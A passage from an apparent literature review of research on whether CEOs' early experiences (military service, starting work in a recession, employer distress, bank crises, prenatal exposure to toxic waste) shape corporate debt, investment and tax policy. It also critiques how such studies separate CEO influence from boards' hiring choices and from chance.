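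Malmendier and colleagues' original sample included only 12 veterans of the Korean War and eight of the Vietnam War, too few to show much. They repeated the analysis on a later sample of about 1,500 firms and again found no link between leverage and service in those two wars. By then, Second World War veterans ran the firm in less than 1% of the observations, so they could not retest the link they had originally found for that group.

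Later studies of debt disagree. A 2016 study by Lai and colleagues, cited by Lang, You and colleagues, found higher leverage and weaker operating performance at companies run by managers with military backgrounds. If that holds for managers too young to have served in the Second World War, the higher borrowing is not limited to one generation.

Even if the effect is specific to Second World War veterans, the war may not have caused it, since many of these men also grew up in the Depression and built their careers in the post-war boom. The study therefore links the same generation to cautious borrowing through childhood and to bold borrowing through military service. The two findings use different measures of debt, and neither holds under the other's measure.

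Combat is a less convincing explanation. Malmendier and her co-authors suggest that Second World War veterans were more likely to have fought, but they counted anyone who had served between 1941 and 1945, including men who never left the United States. Korea and Vietnam also involved heavy fighting, but veterans of those wars did not borrow more. Benmelech and Frydman used service in the Marines as a rough proxy for combat experience and found that the 69 Marines among their CEOs did no better or worse in downturns than other veterans. Malmendier and her co-authors also suggest that winning matters, because veterans who won their war may see even personal failures as part of a success. This would explain the difference between wars, but one victory is not enough to test it.

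The difference between conscripts and volunteers does not resolve the disagreement either. The effect on borrowing was strongest for the Second World War, when so many men had no choice about serving. It should have been weakest for that war if it arose because risk-loving men volunteered and later borrowed heavily. Benmelech and Frydman's results for investment also hold when their estimates rely on the draft. Still, the draft left future executives some choice. From 1951, men could defer their service to attend college, which most future CEOs did. The armed forces also selected whom to promote or train as officers, and 92% of the 483 veterans whose rank Benmelech and Frydman could find had been officers.

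### Following rules and avoiding risk

Later studies have mostly examined how veterans handle taxes, accounts and research. They support the idea that veterans are more careful in some areas and help distinguish respect for rules from dislike of risk.

Tax avoidance is a useful test because it is usually legal and many shareholders welcome it. *Managerial Characteristics and Corporate Taxes* (Law and Mills, 2014) studied 1,787 American firms from 1992 to 2011. Firms run by veterans paid tax at a rate 1 to 2 percentage points higher than other firms, or an extra $1 million to $2 million a year for a typical firm. They also had fewer subsidiaries in tax havens and set aside 50% to 60% less for tax claims that the authorities might reject. The published version, *Military experience and corporate tax avoidance* (2017), has the same estimate of the extra tax.

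Law and Mills tried harder than Benmelech and Frydman to rule out the influence of the firm. When they paired each veteran's firm with a similar one from the same industry, the gap in tax rates was still about 2 points. They also statistically separated the effects of managers from those of firms, and report that military service was the only personal trait they studied that still explained tax policy. But they concede they cannot tell whether veterans change firms or firms choose veterans. Their birth-year instrument has the same problem as Benmelech and Frydman's. It appears to imply that service raises a firm's tax rate by about 24 points, more than ten times the ordinary estimate.

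Veterans may pay more tax because they think it is right, because they were trained to obey, or because they dislike the risk of a dispute. *Drilled to obey?* (Koch‐Bayram and Wernicke, 2018) offers some support for the obedience explanation. It found that CEOs who were veterans were less likely to be involved in enforcement cases from the American securities regulator or to have received stock options on suspiciously favorable dates. HEC Paris' *Why Atypical CEOs Have An Edge* puts the sample at 1,265 CEOs. The difference was larger at firms with stricter board oversight, which suggests obedience rather than private principles, since a CEO with firm principles should behave well whether or not the board is watching.

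*Playing it ethical or safe?*, a study of 4,392 Chinese listed firms from 2006 to 2022, suggests that executives with military experience dislike risk. Managers can make profits look better by changing accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or by changing the business itself, for instance by postponing research until next year. Outsiders usually find the second method harder to challenge. Firms with military executives used the first method less and the second more, so these executives do not seem to object to flattering the accounts as such. Some may cut research to reach a profit target, which would be another reason why veterans' firms might spend less on it.

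Dong and colleagues, whose work on famine also covered military service, found that Chinese firms led by veterans applied for fewer patents, mainly because they employed fewer research staff. To test whether the CEO was responsible, they compared changes in innovation around mandatory CEO departures, whose timing the board doesn't choose, with changes at other firms. The result held, but boards still chose the successors, as they did in the successions Bernile and colleagues studied.

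The Chinese and American results are similar for research spending but differ for physical investment and debt. Chinese veterans favoured investment in physical assets, whereas Benmelech and Frydman found less of it under American veterans. Chinese veterans also borrowed conservatively, unlike the American veterans of the Second World War. Military service therefore does not seem to produce one general attitude to risk across all decisions and countries.

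Benmelech and Frydman found that the reductions in investment and research came from CEOs who had served for four years or less. Those who had served longer did not differ significantly from other CEOs, although they should differ most if service shaped their characters. Law and Mills found that neither longer service nor attendance at a military academy made any difference to taxes. Age at enlistment did not clearly matter either. The estimates for investment and research were about the same for CEOs who had joined by the age of 24 and those who had joined later, though the figures for late joiners are imprecise. A short period of training could have its full effect within the first year or two, but the same pattern would appear if people who served briefly and then went into business were already different from those who never served.

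## Starting a career in a recession or a failing firm

Future executives usually take their first job at about the age when others join the army, and that job may shape them too. *Shaped by Booms and Busts* (Schoar and Zuo, 2011, revised until 2017) compared CEOs who reached working age in a recession with CEOs who did so in better years. *Looking in the Rearview Mirror* (Dittmar and Duchin, 2016) studied managers who had worked for companies in financial trouble. Both studies found that executives who had been through hard times later borrowed and invested less than others. The results differ on cash holdings, which were lower under CEOs who started in a recession and higher under managers who had seen an employer struggle.

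### Why the year someone turned 24

Schoar and Zuo did not use the year each CEO actually started work. A student who sees that firms have stopped hiring can stay at university another two years, and the best-informed students may be the most likely to do so. People who start work in a recession could therefore differ from others before their careers begin.

Schoar and Zuo count anyone who turned 24, the most common starting age in the data, in a recession year as a "recession CEO". They use the year people turned 24 because people can't choose it. The same reasoning applies to using exposure to the draft in place of actual military service. For example, a man born in 1950 turned 24 in 1974, during a long recession, so he counts even if he stayed at law school until 1976.

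Only 21% of the CEOs started work at exactly 24, so the method puts some people in the wrong group. These errors probably make the effect of starting work in a recession look smaller than it is.

A more serious weakness is that everyone born in the same year gets the same label, recession starter or not. Schoar and Zuo compare CEOs born in the same decade, which removes slow changes between generations. But these CEOs came of working age during only a handful of recessions, so anything else unusual about those birth years would look like an effect of the economy. In a placebo test, Schoar and Zuo assigned the recession label at random 1,000 times, and only 4% of the runs gave a result for leverage as strong as the real one. But the random labels were scattered across birth years instead of shared by everyone born in the same year, so the test may make a chance result look less likely than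 it is.

### Smaller employers and a quicker rise

Schoar and Zuo had complete job histories for 2,058 CEOs of large American firms, who took 22 years on average to reach the top. Recession CEOs got there about a year and a half sooner. Overall, 18% of the CEOs started at a private firm, and recession CEOs were 4.3 percentage points more likely to do so. Nine percent started at one of ten companies known for producing CEOs, such as IBM and General Electric, and recession CEOs were 3.1 points less likely to do so. The first listed company they worked for had 25% lower sales, and the company they eventually ran was 20% smaller. In a larger sample of about 5,300 CEOs with less complete histories, the gaps in time to the top and company size were smaller, at 0.9 years and 13%.

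To find out how much of this depended on the first job, Schoar and Zuo controlled for the size of the first listed employer and for whether the CEO had started at a private firm. These controls halved the gap in the size of the company that CEOs went on to run and reduced the gap in the time they took to become CEO by about a quarter.

A recession can therefore change the course of a person's career for decades without changing their attitude to risk. For example, a graduate whom General Electric would have hired in a good year might join a small manufacturer instead, learn how small manufacturers work, and end up running one.

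A recession may also lead people to choose a different career before their first job. Grenet, Grönqvist and colleagues, in *How Early Career Choices Adjust to Economic Crises*, studied Swedish students during the deep recession of the early 1990s, which hit manufacturing and construction hardest. Students whose fathers lost jobs in those industries were more likely to choose careers tied to safer ones, and they later had higher employment and earnings. These were ordinary workers rather than executives.

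### Less debt and lower costs

Schoar and Zuo then compared the policies of different CEOs at the same firm, in a sample of 4,152 CEOs who had each stayed for at least three years.

| | Average firm | Gap under recession CEOs (points) | Gap relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital investment, % of assets | 8.0 | −0.4 | −5% |
| Research and development, % of assets | 3.7 | −0.4 | −11% |
| Overheads, % of assets | 29.4 | −1.2 | −4% |
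| Leverage, % | 16.1 | −0.8 | −5% |
| Annual sales growth, % | 15.8 | −1.6 | −10% |
| Tax rate, % | 21.9 | +1.7 | +8% |

Share-price volatility was also about 4% lower. All the gaps in the table are statistically significant, but most are small. A company with assets worth $1 billion would have about $153 million of debt under a recession CEO instead of $161 million. Bernile and colleagues reported a gap in leverage more than eight times as large between medium and extreme disaster exposure.

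Recession CEOs made about as many acquisitions as other CEOs. They also held less cash, which is inconsistent with caution. Schoar and Zuo offer a possible explanation, which they did not test. American companies used to leave cash in foreign subsidiaries to avoid the tax on bringing it home, and recession CEOs, who avoid less tax, would have had less reason to do this.

CEOs who started their careers in a recession also behaved the same way in later recessions as they did at other times. This is some evidence against the theory that memories of bad times influence decisions mainly when the present resembles the past.

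Schoar and Zuo conclude that the first job explains much of the recession effect, but they report controls for it only in their analysis of careers. Career diversion is a well-supported explanation of where recession CEOs work. However, they do not show whether the gaps in debt and investment shrink when they compare CEOs with similar first employers, so career diversion remains untested as an explanation of how recession CEOs borrow.

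The claim that the start of a career matters more than childhood also needs better evidence. In a 2014 draft, Schoar and Zuo reported that recessions at labour-market entry explained management style but recessions in early childhood did not. The 2017 version repeats the claim, but its tables contain no estimate for childhood recessions. A first job during the Depression cannot explain the caution that Malmendier and colleagues found among CEOs born in the 1920s, because those CEOs turned 24 between 1944 and 1953.

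### Working for a company in distress

A recession is a rough measure of what a young manager went through, since many firms do well in one. Dittmar and Duchin looked at what happened to each manager's own employers. They followed more than 9,000 American managers, about 5,200 of them CEOs and 4,000 chief financial officers, according to a summary by Goyal (2016) for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. Using data from 1980 to 2011, they identified distress from bankruptcies, bond ratings, sudden falls in cash flow and poor share returns. They counted only trouble at firms other than the manager's current one, so that a company's own past difficulties could not explain its present caution. They also used experience in jobs below CEO, where a manager is less likely to have caused the trouble.

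Of the CEOs, 23.8% had seen an earlier employer in distress. Goyal reports that their firms had 7% to 13% less debt than other firms, 5% to 12% more cash, and 5% to 10% less capital investment. Chief financial officers (CFOs) with the same history had a similar effect on debt and cash but none on investment, which fits their role. CEOs who had been through distress did not necessarily appoint CFOs who had, so like-minded CFOs are a less likely explanation here than in the Depression study.

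The effect was stronger in poorly governed firms, where a CEO probably has more freedom. It was also stronger when the distress was recent or came at what Dittmar and Duchin call a salient period in the manager's career. The running average would predict the first of these timing effects, and the idea of a sensitive period would predict the second.

*CEOs' Prior Professional Experiences and Bank Risk* (Cole, Garcia-Feijoo and Hernandez, 2024) applied the same design to 658 CEOs of American commercial banks between 1992 and 2022. The researchers counted a CEO as having had a bad experience if he or she had worked below the level of CEO at another bank in a year when that bank was in the worst tenth for capital, cash flow or share returns. They also counted work in the industry during the 1980s savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among American banks and mortgage lenders. On average,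 banks kept 10% of their assets in cash and government securities. With controls, the researchers estimate that this share was about 2 percentage points higher under CEOs with a bad experience. Those CEOs' banks also had more capital to absorb losses.

Cole and his co-authors then split the experiences into recent and older ones, using the average time since the last one, eight years, as the cutoff. Recent experiences had almost the full effect, while older ones had no statistically significant effect. For bankers, most of the added caution may therefore disappear within about a decade.

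Varied careers, rather than bad experiences, may explain part of the result. Banks also had slightly lower leverage when their CEOs had worked at one of the *best*-performing banks. Someone who has worked for six banks is more likely to have seen both a very good year and a very bad one than someone who has worked for two, and Cole and his co-authors do not list the number of past employers among their controls. Such careers have become more common. Fortune (2026) reports a study finding that future CEOs now spend about ten more years working outside the company they will lead than in 2000.

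### Fear, skill or a different path

Early work experience could make executives cautious by changing their attitude to risk, teaching them to run a company cheaply, or leading them to employers that were already cautious. Schoar and Zuo separate the general effect of the recession from that of the first employer, but they don't separate attitudes from skills. A young manager can learn to fear debt or to cut costs, both in a recession and at a small firm.

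CEOs who started their careers in a recession had overheads lower by 1.2% of assets, but their return on assets was no higher than other CEOs'. If they had cut only waste, the saving should have appeared as extra profit. Their sales also grew more slowly, so some of the spending they cut may have been bringing in customers.

Investors still seem to value recession CEOs. In *Recession CEOs Have an Edge* (2016), Schoar and Zuo report that share prices rose when firms announced they were appointing one, and infer that such managers are in short supply. Investors may also have taken the announcement as a sign that the board had decided to cut costs, which could have raised the share price whoever got the job.

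*A safe pair of hands?*, a study of American bank CEOs, offers clearer evidence that careers teach skills. When states opened their banking markets to outside competitors, CEOs who had worked at several banks were more likely to make acquisitions than those who had worked at only one. Their acquisitions also performed better, because these CEOs were better at finding and absorbing banks unlike their own. The skills executives learn at work therefore don't always make them cautious.

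Bad times affect executives' later policies more than good times do, which suggests that these experiences change attitudes or beliefs. Goyal reports that good experiences at earlier employers had hardly any effect on later policy, and Schoar and Zuo found nothing distinctive about CEOs who had started in a boom. If executives mainly learned skills in their early jobs, those who started in a boom should have learned some too, such as how to manage fast growth.

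Dittmar also favours this explanation. In CPA Practice Advisor's *Why Some Companies Overhold Cash Reserves* (2013), she said that "managers' experiences change their beliefs and preferences for taking risk" and that managers who have seen distress overestimate how much cash they need. A 2013 draft of her study with Duchin, described in Fox Business' *Battle Scars May Help Explain Risk Averse Corporate America*, gives some support for the second point. An extra dollar of cash added 10.6 to 16.3 cents less to a firm's market value if the CEO had been through distress, apparently because investors thought these firms were saving too much. Dittmar and Duchin accept that ordinary CEOs may instead underestimate risk, in which case the cautious ones come closer to the right level.

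Diversion is harder to rule out, because a manager who leaves a failing company may get offers only from conservative ones. In the same draft, cash rose by 2.4% to 5.5% of assets in the year after a CEO with experience of distress took over, so the firms' high cash holdings did not simply predate the new CEO.

### Lessons learned in middle age

The running average predicts that a crisis at 45 will affect an executive's approach to risk, whereas such a crisis should make little difference if only childhood or the first years of work matter. With the weights that fit households, an event five years ago would count about three times as much for a 58-year-old as one at 24. Research on bankers and company directors supports the view that people keep learning, which matters for AI company leaders who first encountered the idea of an AI catastrophe as adults.

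In *Do bank CEOs learn from crisis experiences?*, Yu (2025) studied 426 CEOs of listed American banks between 1995 and 2009. She measured each CEO's exposure to the savings and loan crisis by the rate of bank failures in the state where the CEO worked at the time. In an article for Singapore Management University, Yu compares a CEO from a state where 7% of banks failed with one from a state where 3.1% did. Shares in the first CEO's bank returned about 3% more during the 2008 crisis.

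The effect was stronger for people who were already top executives in the 1980s, when most were probably in their thirties or forties, than for those in junior roles. Ahmed, Christensen and their co-authors also found that banks took less risk and performed better around 2008 if their leaders had been executives or directors during the earlier crisis, so having responsibility during a crisis may matter more than being young at the time.

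These CEOs were also cautious about the specific risks that had contributed to the earlier crisis. Their banks made fewer property loans, traded fewer derivatives and were less exposed to changes in interest rates. The banks had fewer bad loans, and their profits were no lower. The CEOs' caution seems to come more from knowing how banks fail than from a general fear of risk.

Yu's results suggest that the lesson lasted twenty years, while Cole and colleagues found that older experiences had little effect. When they separated the savings and loan crisis from other bad experiences, it mostly made no difference. But they counted anyone who had worked in the industry in the 1980s, about half of their CEOs, whereas Yu measured how bad the crisis was where each person worked. Perhaps only a severe crisis has a lasting effect.

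Adult experience can also make people bolder. In *It's not so bad*, Gopalan, Gormley and Kalda (2020) studied directors who sat on the boards of two companies when one went bankrupt. They compared the other company's policies before and after the bankruptcy, using 261 bankruptcies between 1994 and 2013 and 718 of these other companies. After the bankruptcies, the other companies increased their debt relative to their cash, and their share prices became more volatile.

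Selective hiring cannot easily explain this increase in risk, because the directors had already served on those boards for more than six years on average. Risk did not change at companies whose shared director had left before the bankruptcy. The increase was also concentrated among companies whose directors had seen a quick, cheap bankruptcy, which suggests that these directors had learned that failure costs less than they had thought. In *Directors' Bankruptcy Experience and Financial Reporting Choices*, García Osma and her co-authors found that directors who had been through a cheap bankruptcy also became more tolerant of managers who changed how the business operated to make its profits look better.

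Executives may learn the opposite lesson from bankruptcy because they lose more from it than directors do. According to *How costly is corporate bankruptcy for top executives?*, about half of the CEOs of bankrupt firms did not stay in full-time work, and their median loss of income was worth $4 million. Gopalan and colleagues found that directors lost few other board seats after a low-cost bankruptcy. What adults learn from a disaster may therefore depend on how much they personally lost.

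## Whether executives change firms or firms choose them

A board that wants its company to borrow less can look for a cautious CEO. If it picks one who lived through a flood as a child, the company's debt will fall after the appointment, and a researcher may attribute the fall to the flood even though the board had already decided on it. Such matching could explain much of the evidence on CEOs' early lives. Chance could explain some of it too, because firms' policies drift for many reasons and most CEOs serve only a few years.

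### Boards that hire for a purpose

Matching between firms and CEOs can produce an apparent effect even if CEOs have no influence. Suppose half of all boards want leverage of 20%, the other half want 30%, and every CEO does exactly as the board asks. Candidates who lived through a flood come across as careful, so cautious boards fill 60% of their vacancies with them, while the other boards fill 40%. Average leverage is then 24% under flood CEOs and 26% under the rest. This gap of 2 percentage points is about as large as some effects researchers have reported.

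Boards may choose CEOs whose attitude to risk matches their own. Firm fixed effects remove the resulting differences in risk-taking between firms if each board always wants the same level of risk. They don't remove the effect of a board replacing its CEO because it now wants more or less risk.

Bertrand and Schoar describe two ways company policy could come to reflect differences between managers. Managers may impose their own styles where boards and shareholders have little control over them. Or boards may choose managers for their styles, for instance by appointing an aggressive manager when the firm needs to grow through acquisitions. If boards do this, a firm whose best strategy never changed would keep hiring managers with the same style, and a researcher comparing its successive CEOs would find no differences between them.

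The executive still matters if the board has chosen well. A board that wants acquisitions needs someone who can find targets and close deals, and a childhood that made a candidate bold may be part of why they can. In that case the early experience changed the person and the person changed the firm, but the firm would have hired somebody similar if this candidate had never existed. Asking what the company would have done under a different CEO is therefore not quite the same as asking what it would have done if this CEO had had a different childhood.

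If executives impose their styles on firms, rather than being chosen for them, the effects of those styles should be strongest where boards are weak. Dittmar and Duchin found that executives' past experience of distress had stronger effects in poorly governed firms. This is evidence that matching does not fully explain these effects, though a weak board may also let a departing CEO choose a like-minded successor.

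### When the firm did not choose the moment

A planned succession is poor evidence of a CEO's influence because the board may have replaced the CEO to change the firm's policy. Deaths and sudden illnesses are more useful because they force a change of CEO that the board had not sought.

Bernile and his co-authors used this idea in a small test of 41 successions, but they acknowledge that boards could have hired the new CEOs to make the changes that followed. Even when an outside event determines the timing of a vacancy, the board chooses who fills it. A board that had put up with a cautious founder for twenty years might use his death as a chance to appoint someone bolder.

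Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2011), in *Managers Who Lack Style*, used far more data, a panel of 8,615 American firms from 1990 to 2007. They looked at CEO changes that followed deaths, health problems and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirements, and found no significant sign of unusual shifts in asset growth, investment, leverage or profitability. They call this surprising, given how much earlier research had credited to managers' styles.

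The published version of their study, *Managers with and without Style* (2013), compares these cases with departures that were not forced on the firm from outside. Policy did change unusually sharply after those departures, and the changes were larger where the firm probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and his co-authors infer that managers have styles and that boards anticipate them when choosing a successor, which is what matching predicts.

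The lack of policy change after CEOs' deaths could mean that CEOs have little influence over policy. But a board that was content with its late CEO's policies may also have looked for someone similar, in which case policy would stay the same however powerful CEOs were.

The test could also miss modest effects. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to the CEO, changes in a firm's leverage over a few years have a standard deviation of 8 points. If differences in style between old and new CEOs added variation with a standard deviation of 3 points, the total would rise only to 8.5, because independent sources of variation combine as √(8² + 3²). A researcher looking for unusually large changes would have trouble detecting that increase. The effect would be easier to detect if the researcher already knew which new CEOs ought to be bolder, because averaging over them would largely cancel out the unrelated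 changes. So Fee and his co-authors' result is strong evidence against the idea that each new CEO substantially changes the firm's policies, but weaker evidence against an effect of 2 or 3 points from a particular childhood experience.

### Pollution before birth

In *Hazed and confused*, Ieong, Rau and Wu (2023) argue that parents' choice of risky places to live could explain the results of the disaster study, which Rau co-wrote. They wanted an exposure that parents could not have chosen, so they studied toxic waste near the mother's home before the CEO was born.

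*Toxic Biases in CEO Selection* (Rau, Wu and Ieong, 2025), a later version of the same project, puts more weight on how firms choose their leaders. The exposure comes from Superfund sites, heavily contaminated places that the American government began to clean up under a 1980 law. Most of the pollution was in soil or water, and only about 5% of the sites had contaminated the air. All but two of the CEOs were born before President Carter proposed the law in 1979, so their parents are unlikely to have known about the danger.

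The researchers started with 7,890 CEOs of large American firms between 1992 and 2018 and found American birth counties for 3,001 of them. They used archived documents to work out when each site was accumulating pollutants, then measured each CEO's exposure as the number of sites polluting their birth county in the year they were born. Mary Barra of General Motors, for example, was born in 1961 in Oakland County, Michigan, where three of the five sites were already active, so her exposure is 3. In all, 734 CEOs had an exposure of at least 1.

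For debt, cash and volatility, Rau and colleagues compare CEOs of the same firm while controlling for the CEO's birth county and birth year. The birth-county control means the estimates draw on CEOs born in the same county at different times, such as before and after a dump opened. This is a better comparison than one between polluted and clean counties, which differ in many ways. The exposed CEOs came from counties with less poverty than the others, presumably because industry brought jobs as well as waste.

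With these controls, one polluting site is associated with leverage that is 3.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 21.2%. Cash as a share of assets is 1.3 percentage points lower, although a gap that size would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The firms' share prices are more volatile, and their new bonds pay 0.64 percentage points more interest. Kink, the measure of unused tax savings, is 0.8 lower, which means the firms borrow more aggressively.

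The boldness does not seem to improve firms' performance. When an exposed CEO's firm announces an acquisition, its three-day stock return is about half a percentage point lower than other buyers'. Return on assets is also lower, and boards force out exposed CEOs more often. Yet these CEOs are more likely to run one of the top 50 firms on Fortune's list of most admired companies. Rau and colleagues interpret this combination as a sign of large gambles, some of which succeed.

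As in the disaster study, simple averages show much less. Leverage is 21.4% at firms with exposed CEOs and 21.1% at other firms, and firms with exposed CEOs hold slightly more cash, not less.

Two checks on the biological explanation do not support the leverage result. The first separates chemicals known to harm development from other contaminants, because these should do the most damage to an unborn child's brain. Most outcomes moved in the expected direction, but leverage was slightly lower for CEOs exposed to the harmful chemicals. The second looks at pollution after birth. The paper reports that its effects are weaker, which would suggest that prenatal exposure, rather than the neighbourhood, is the cause. But the leverage estimate for exposure after birth is highly significant and far too large to believe, since it implies that doubling the years of childhood exposure would raise a firm's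 debt by 275% of its assets.

### Promotion as a contest

Rau and colleagues also found that exposed CEOs were less likely than others to have come from outside the firm. Their explanation draws on a model of promotion by Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor. Suppose five managers are competing to be the next CEO. Four choose projects that are certain to earn $10 million. The fifth chooses a project that will earn either $20 million or nothing, with equal odds. All five projects earn the same on average, but if the board takes the best result as a sign of talent and promotes whoever achieved it, the manager who gambled will win half the time instead of one time in five.

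Some evidence from planned successions fits this model. Rau and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Li and Tong, who found that overconfident insiders were especially likely to get the job when the previous CEO had retired quietly. Those successors then invested too much, and boards dismissed them more often. Insiders fill over 70% of CEO vacancies, so a bias in internal promotion could affect most large firms.

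If contests of this kind select for boldness, childhood or prenatal experiences could affect corporate risk through selection that the firm does not intend, even if boards know nothing about those experiences. This selection would also make a modest effect in the population look larger among CEOs, because the boldest of the exposed managers would reach the top.

The promotion result does not show that exposed managers win more contests, because everyone in the data became a CEO and the researchers could only compare how exposed and unexposed CEOs got the job. The result could mean that exposed managers are more likely to win internal contests, or that outside firms are less willing to hire them. About 30% of American babies were born in counties with active sites, compared with 24.5% of the CEOs, so exposed people are under-represented among CEOs. The pollution may have kept some of them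 out of management altogether, but the figures are not direct evidence that boards favour those who remain.

Rau and colleagues looked for signs of gambling before the promotion. When an exposed executive who later became CEO held a senior post, the firm took longer to turn its inventory and customers' unpaid bills into cash, by about a week at a typical firm. After the promotion this time shortened again. They call the pattern "load-then-harvest", and accept that company accounts cannot show which executive was responsible. They also report that the differences in the years before promotion, taken together, cannot be distinguished from zero. They count this in favour of their method, but it is a difficulty for their account of gambling, which is supposed to have happened in those years.

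Boards may also know when they are hiring a risk-taker. Exposed CEOs' pay depended less on the share price and its volatility, and Rau and colleagues suggest that firms had recognised these CEOs' taste for risk and tried to restrain it. If boards can recognise that taste in a sitting CEO, they may also be able to recognise it in a candidate.

### Sudden deaths and two instruments

The study's main evidence against matching comes from exposed CEOs who died unexpectedly, from causes such as heart attacks, accidents or fast-moving cancers. Risk should have fallen after the death if the CEO had been responsible for it, but continued under the next CEO if the board had wanted it. Over the following three years, most measures moved back towards caution compared with firms whose unexposed CEO had died.

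The researchers also used two instruments for prenatal exposure. The first is the county's share of its state's births in the CEO's birth year. Firms tend to hire CEOs from nearby, so more births near toxic sites should produce more exposed candidates. The second is the party of the state governor shortly before the CEO's birth. Republican governors were more tolerant of toxic releases at a time when states controlled most environmental enforcement.

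The table converts the three sets of estimates to the effect of one polluting site, in percentage points. The last column shows the change after an exposed CEO's death, so it should have the opposite sign to the others.

| | Sample average | Main estimate | Estimate using the instruments | Change after a sudden death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 21.2 | +3.1 | +53.8 | −109.8 |
| Cash as a share of assets | 12.2 | −1.3 | −21.4 | +49.6 |
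| Share-price volatility | 39.0 | +2.1 | +22.9 | −16.6 |
| Return on assets | 4.2 | −1.2 | −7.5 | +22.8 |

The signs of the estimates agree in every row, but the sizes cannot be right, because a firm with debt equal to 21% of its assets cannot cut that ratio by 110 percentage points. The leverage estimate after sudden deaths uses only 205 yearly observations. If each firm supplied all six years around the death, the sample covers about 34 deaths, and at the usual rate only about eight of those CEOs would have been exposed. One or two firms in crisis could determine the result. The test also has the same weakness as the one in the disaster study, because the board chose every successor.

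The instruments are weak, meaning that they barely predict exposure. In the leverage analysis, having a Democratic governor instead of a Republican one lowers a CEO's predicted exposure by less than a hundredth of a site. If a county's share of its state's births rises by 10 percentage points, predicted exposure rises by about a fiftieth of a site. An instrumented estimate divides the instrument's link with leverage by its link with exposure, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. Suppose that people born under Democratic governors ended up running firms with leverage 0.1 points lower, for some reason unrelated to pollution. With the governor as the only instrument, that difference would appear as an effect of about 12 points per site.

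Governors also decide on schools, roads and taxes, and a county whose share of births is rising is probably booming, which could change a child's prospects in many ways. Rau and colleagues checked that the instruments were not closely related to local poverty, employment and earnings, but the result for governors was borderline.

The paper nevertheless describes its instruments as strong. A common rule of thumb is that instruments should score at least 10 on a test of strength. The paper reports two such scores for leverage, 23.5 and 3.7, and relies on the higher one. The lower score probably accounts more fully for the same CEO appearing in the data year after year. The paper also reports tests that stay reliable when instruments are weak, and the leverage result passes them easily. But those tests still assume that governors and birth rates affect leverage only through pollution, and an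 estimate of 54 points per site is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

Even a perfect instrument, which would remove bias from parents' choices, would not rule out matching between executives and firms. If a coin toss at birth made some people bold, regardless of their parents or home town, firms that wanted to borrow more would still hire the bold ones later. A study of the coin toss would correctly find that it led people to run more indebted firms, but it would not show whether they had raised the debt or had been hired by boards that were about to raise it anyway.

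### Style that comes from noise

Bertrand and Schoar estimated manager fixed effects, which require no theory about childhood, by giving each manager a separate constant in the model alongside the constant for each firm. Their sample covered about 600 firms, and each manager had spent at least three years at each of two or more of them. A manager whose firms have more debt than usual while he is there has a positive constant for leverage. Adding the manager constants raised the share of variation that the model explained by more than four percentage points on average, after an adjustment for the number of constants. Managers seemed to matter most for acquisitions, diversification, dividends, interest coverage and cost-cutting.

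Managers stayed at each firm for a little over five years on average, which is a short time in which to detect a manager's style. Even if a firm's CEOs had no effect on its leverage, and leverage varied at random around 30% with a standard deviation of 6 points from year to year, it would still differ between two successive CEOs. The table shows the average size of that gap.

| Years each CEO serves | Average gap in leverage between two identical CEOs |
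|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 1.5 points |

Statistical tests can allow for this sort of noise, because it also shows up as variation within each CEO's time in office. Noise that lasts is harder to allow for. Suppose a firm's leverage under one CEO is 30, 30, 31, 30 and 29%. Then the firm loses a lawsuit and borrows to pay the damages, just as a new CEO arrives. Under her, leverage is 36, 36, 35, 37 and 36%. A standard test treats the ten years as ten separate pieces of evidence and finds a gap of 6 points, more than thirteen times its standard error. But the gap comes from a single event, the lawsuit, which neither CEO caused. Real leverage behaves much more like this than like a series of coin tosses, because firms carry their debts from one year to the next.

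Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tested the method by reassigning managers to firms at random. A manager's constant should explain nothing about firms where the manager never worked, but the results were generally as strong as those for the real managers. Jointly significant manager constants, which are usually taken as evidence of styles, therefore do not show that managers have them.

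It also does not show that managers have no styles. Their styles could be real but have effects no larger than those of lawsuits, recessions and lucky products. A better test is whether a manager's record at one firm predicts what happens at the next, since the effects of a lawsuit stay with the firm when the manager leaves. Bertrand and Schoar came closer to this with a placebo test that used false joining dates. They found almost no trace of a manager's style at a firm before he arrived, which gives their conclusion some support.

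Even that test can mislead if boards hire executives for their reputations. Bertrand and Schoar point out that a manager may happen to be at a firm during a wave of acquisitions and gain a reputation for making them. Another firm that wants to make acquisitions then hires him. He appears to have a consistent style, although his style caused neither firm's acquisitions.

There is a similar dispute about company performance. Researchers had credited CEOs with a sizeable share of the differences in profitability between firms. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of this share could be chance, because a CEO who serves for four years may just have had four good years. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 with a statistical model that gives less weight to short records, and concluded that the CEO's effect was well above what chance would produce. Fitza answered that it was still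 mostly chance. This dispute is only loosely relevant to borrowing and investment, because profits depend on customers and competitors as well as on the CEO, whereas managers largely decide how much debt a firm has.

### A different test for a named experience

Studies of floods, wars and recessions compare CEOs who share an experience with those who do not and test whether the two groups differ on average, so they do not need to identify each CEO's individual style. Bertrand and Schoar also ran such tests and found that older generations of CEOs were more conservative and that CEOs with an MBA were more aggressive.

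Noise distorts an average much less. In the example of identical CEOs above, two who each serve five years will differ by an average of 3 points purely by chance, but the gaps will be positive about as often as negative. Over 330 successions, roughly the number that support the disaster study's main results, the average gap between exposed and unexposed CEOs would typically be within about 0.2 points of zero. Lasting noise would widen that margin, perhaps several times over, but an average gap of 3 points would still be hard to explain by luck alone. The failure that Jarosiewicz and Ross found in manager fixed effects therefore does not apply to these studies.

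For a specific experience, the equivalent check is to assign the experience at random and leave the managers at their firms. When Bernile and his co-authors gave CEOs random birth counties, they got results as strong as the real ones in fewer than 2% of runs. The test is less reassuring for the pollution study. With 1,000 sets of random birth counties, a significant effect on leverage like the real one appeared in 8.7% of runs, when a sound test should produce one in no more than 5%. The rate was above 5% for nine of the 24 outcomes and reached 13% for credit ratings. These rates suggest that the method finds effects somewhat too easily, so barely significant results deserve little weight, although Rau and colleagues conclude that chance does not explain their findings. When they instead replaced each CEO's county with one of its ten nearest neighbours, the effect on leverage was not significant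 in any of the 100 runs.

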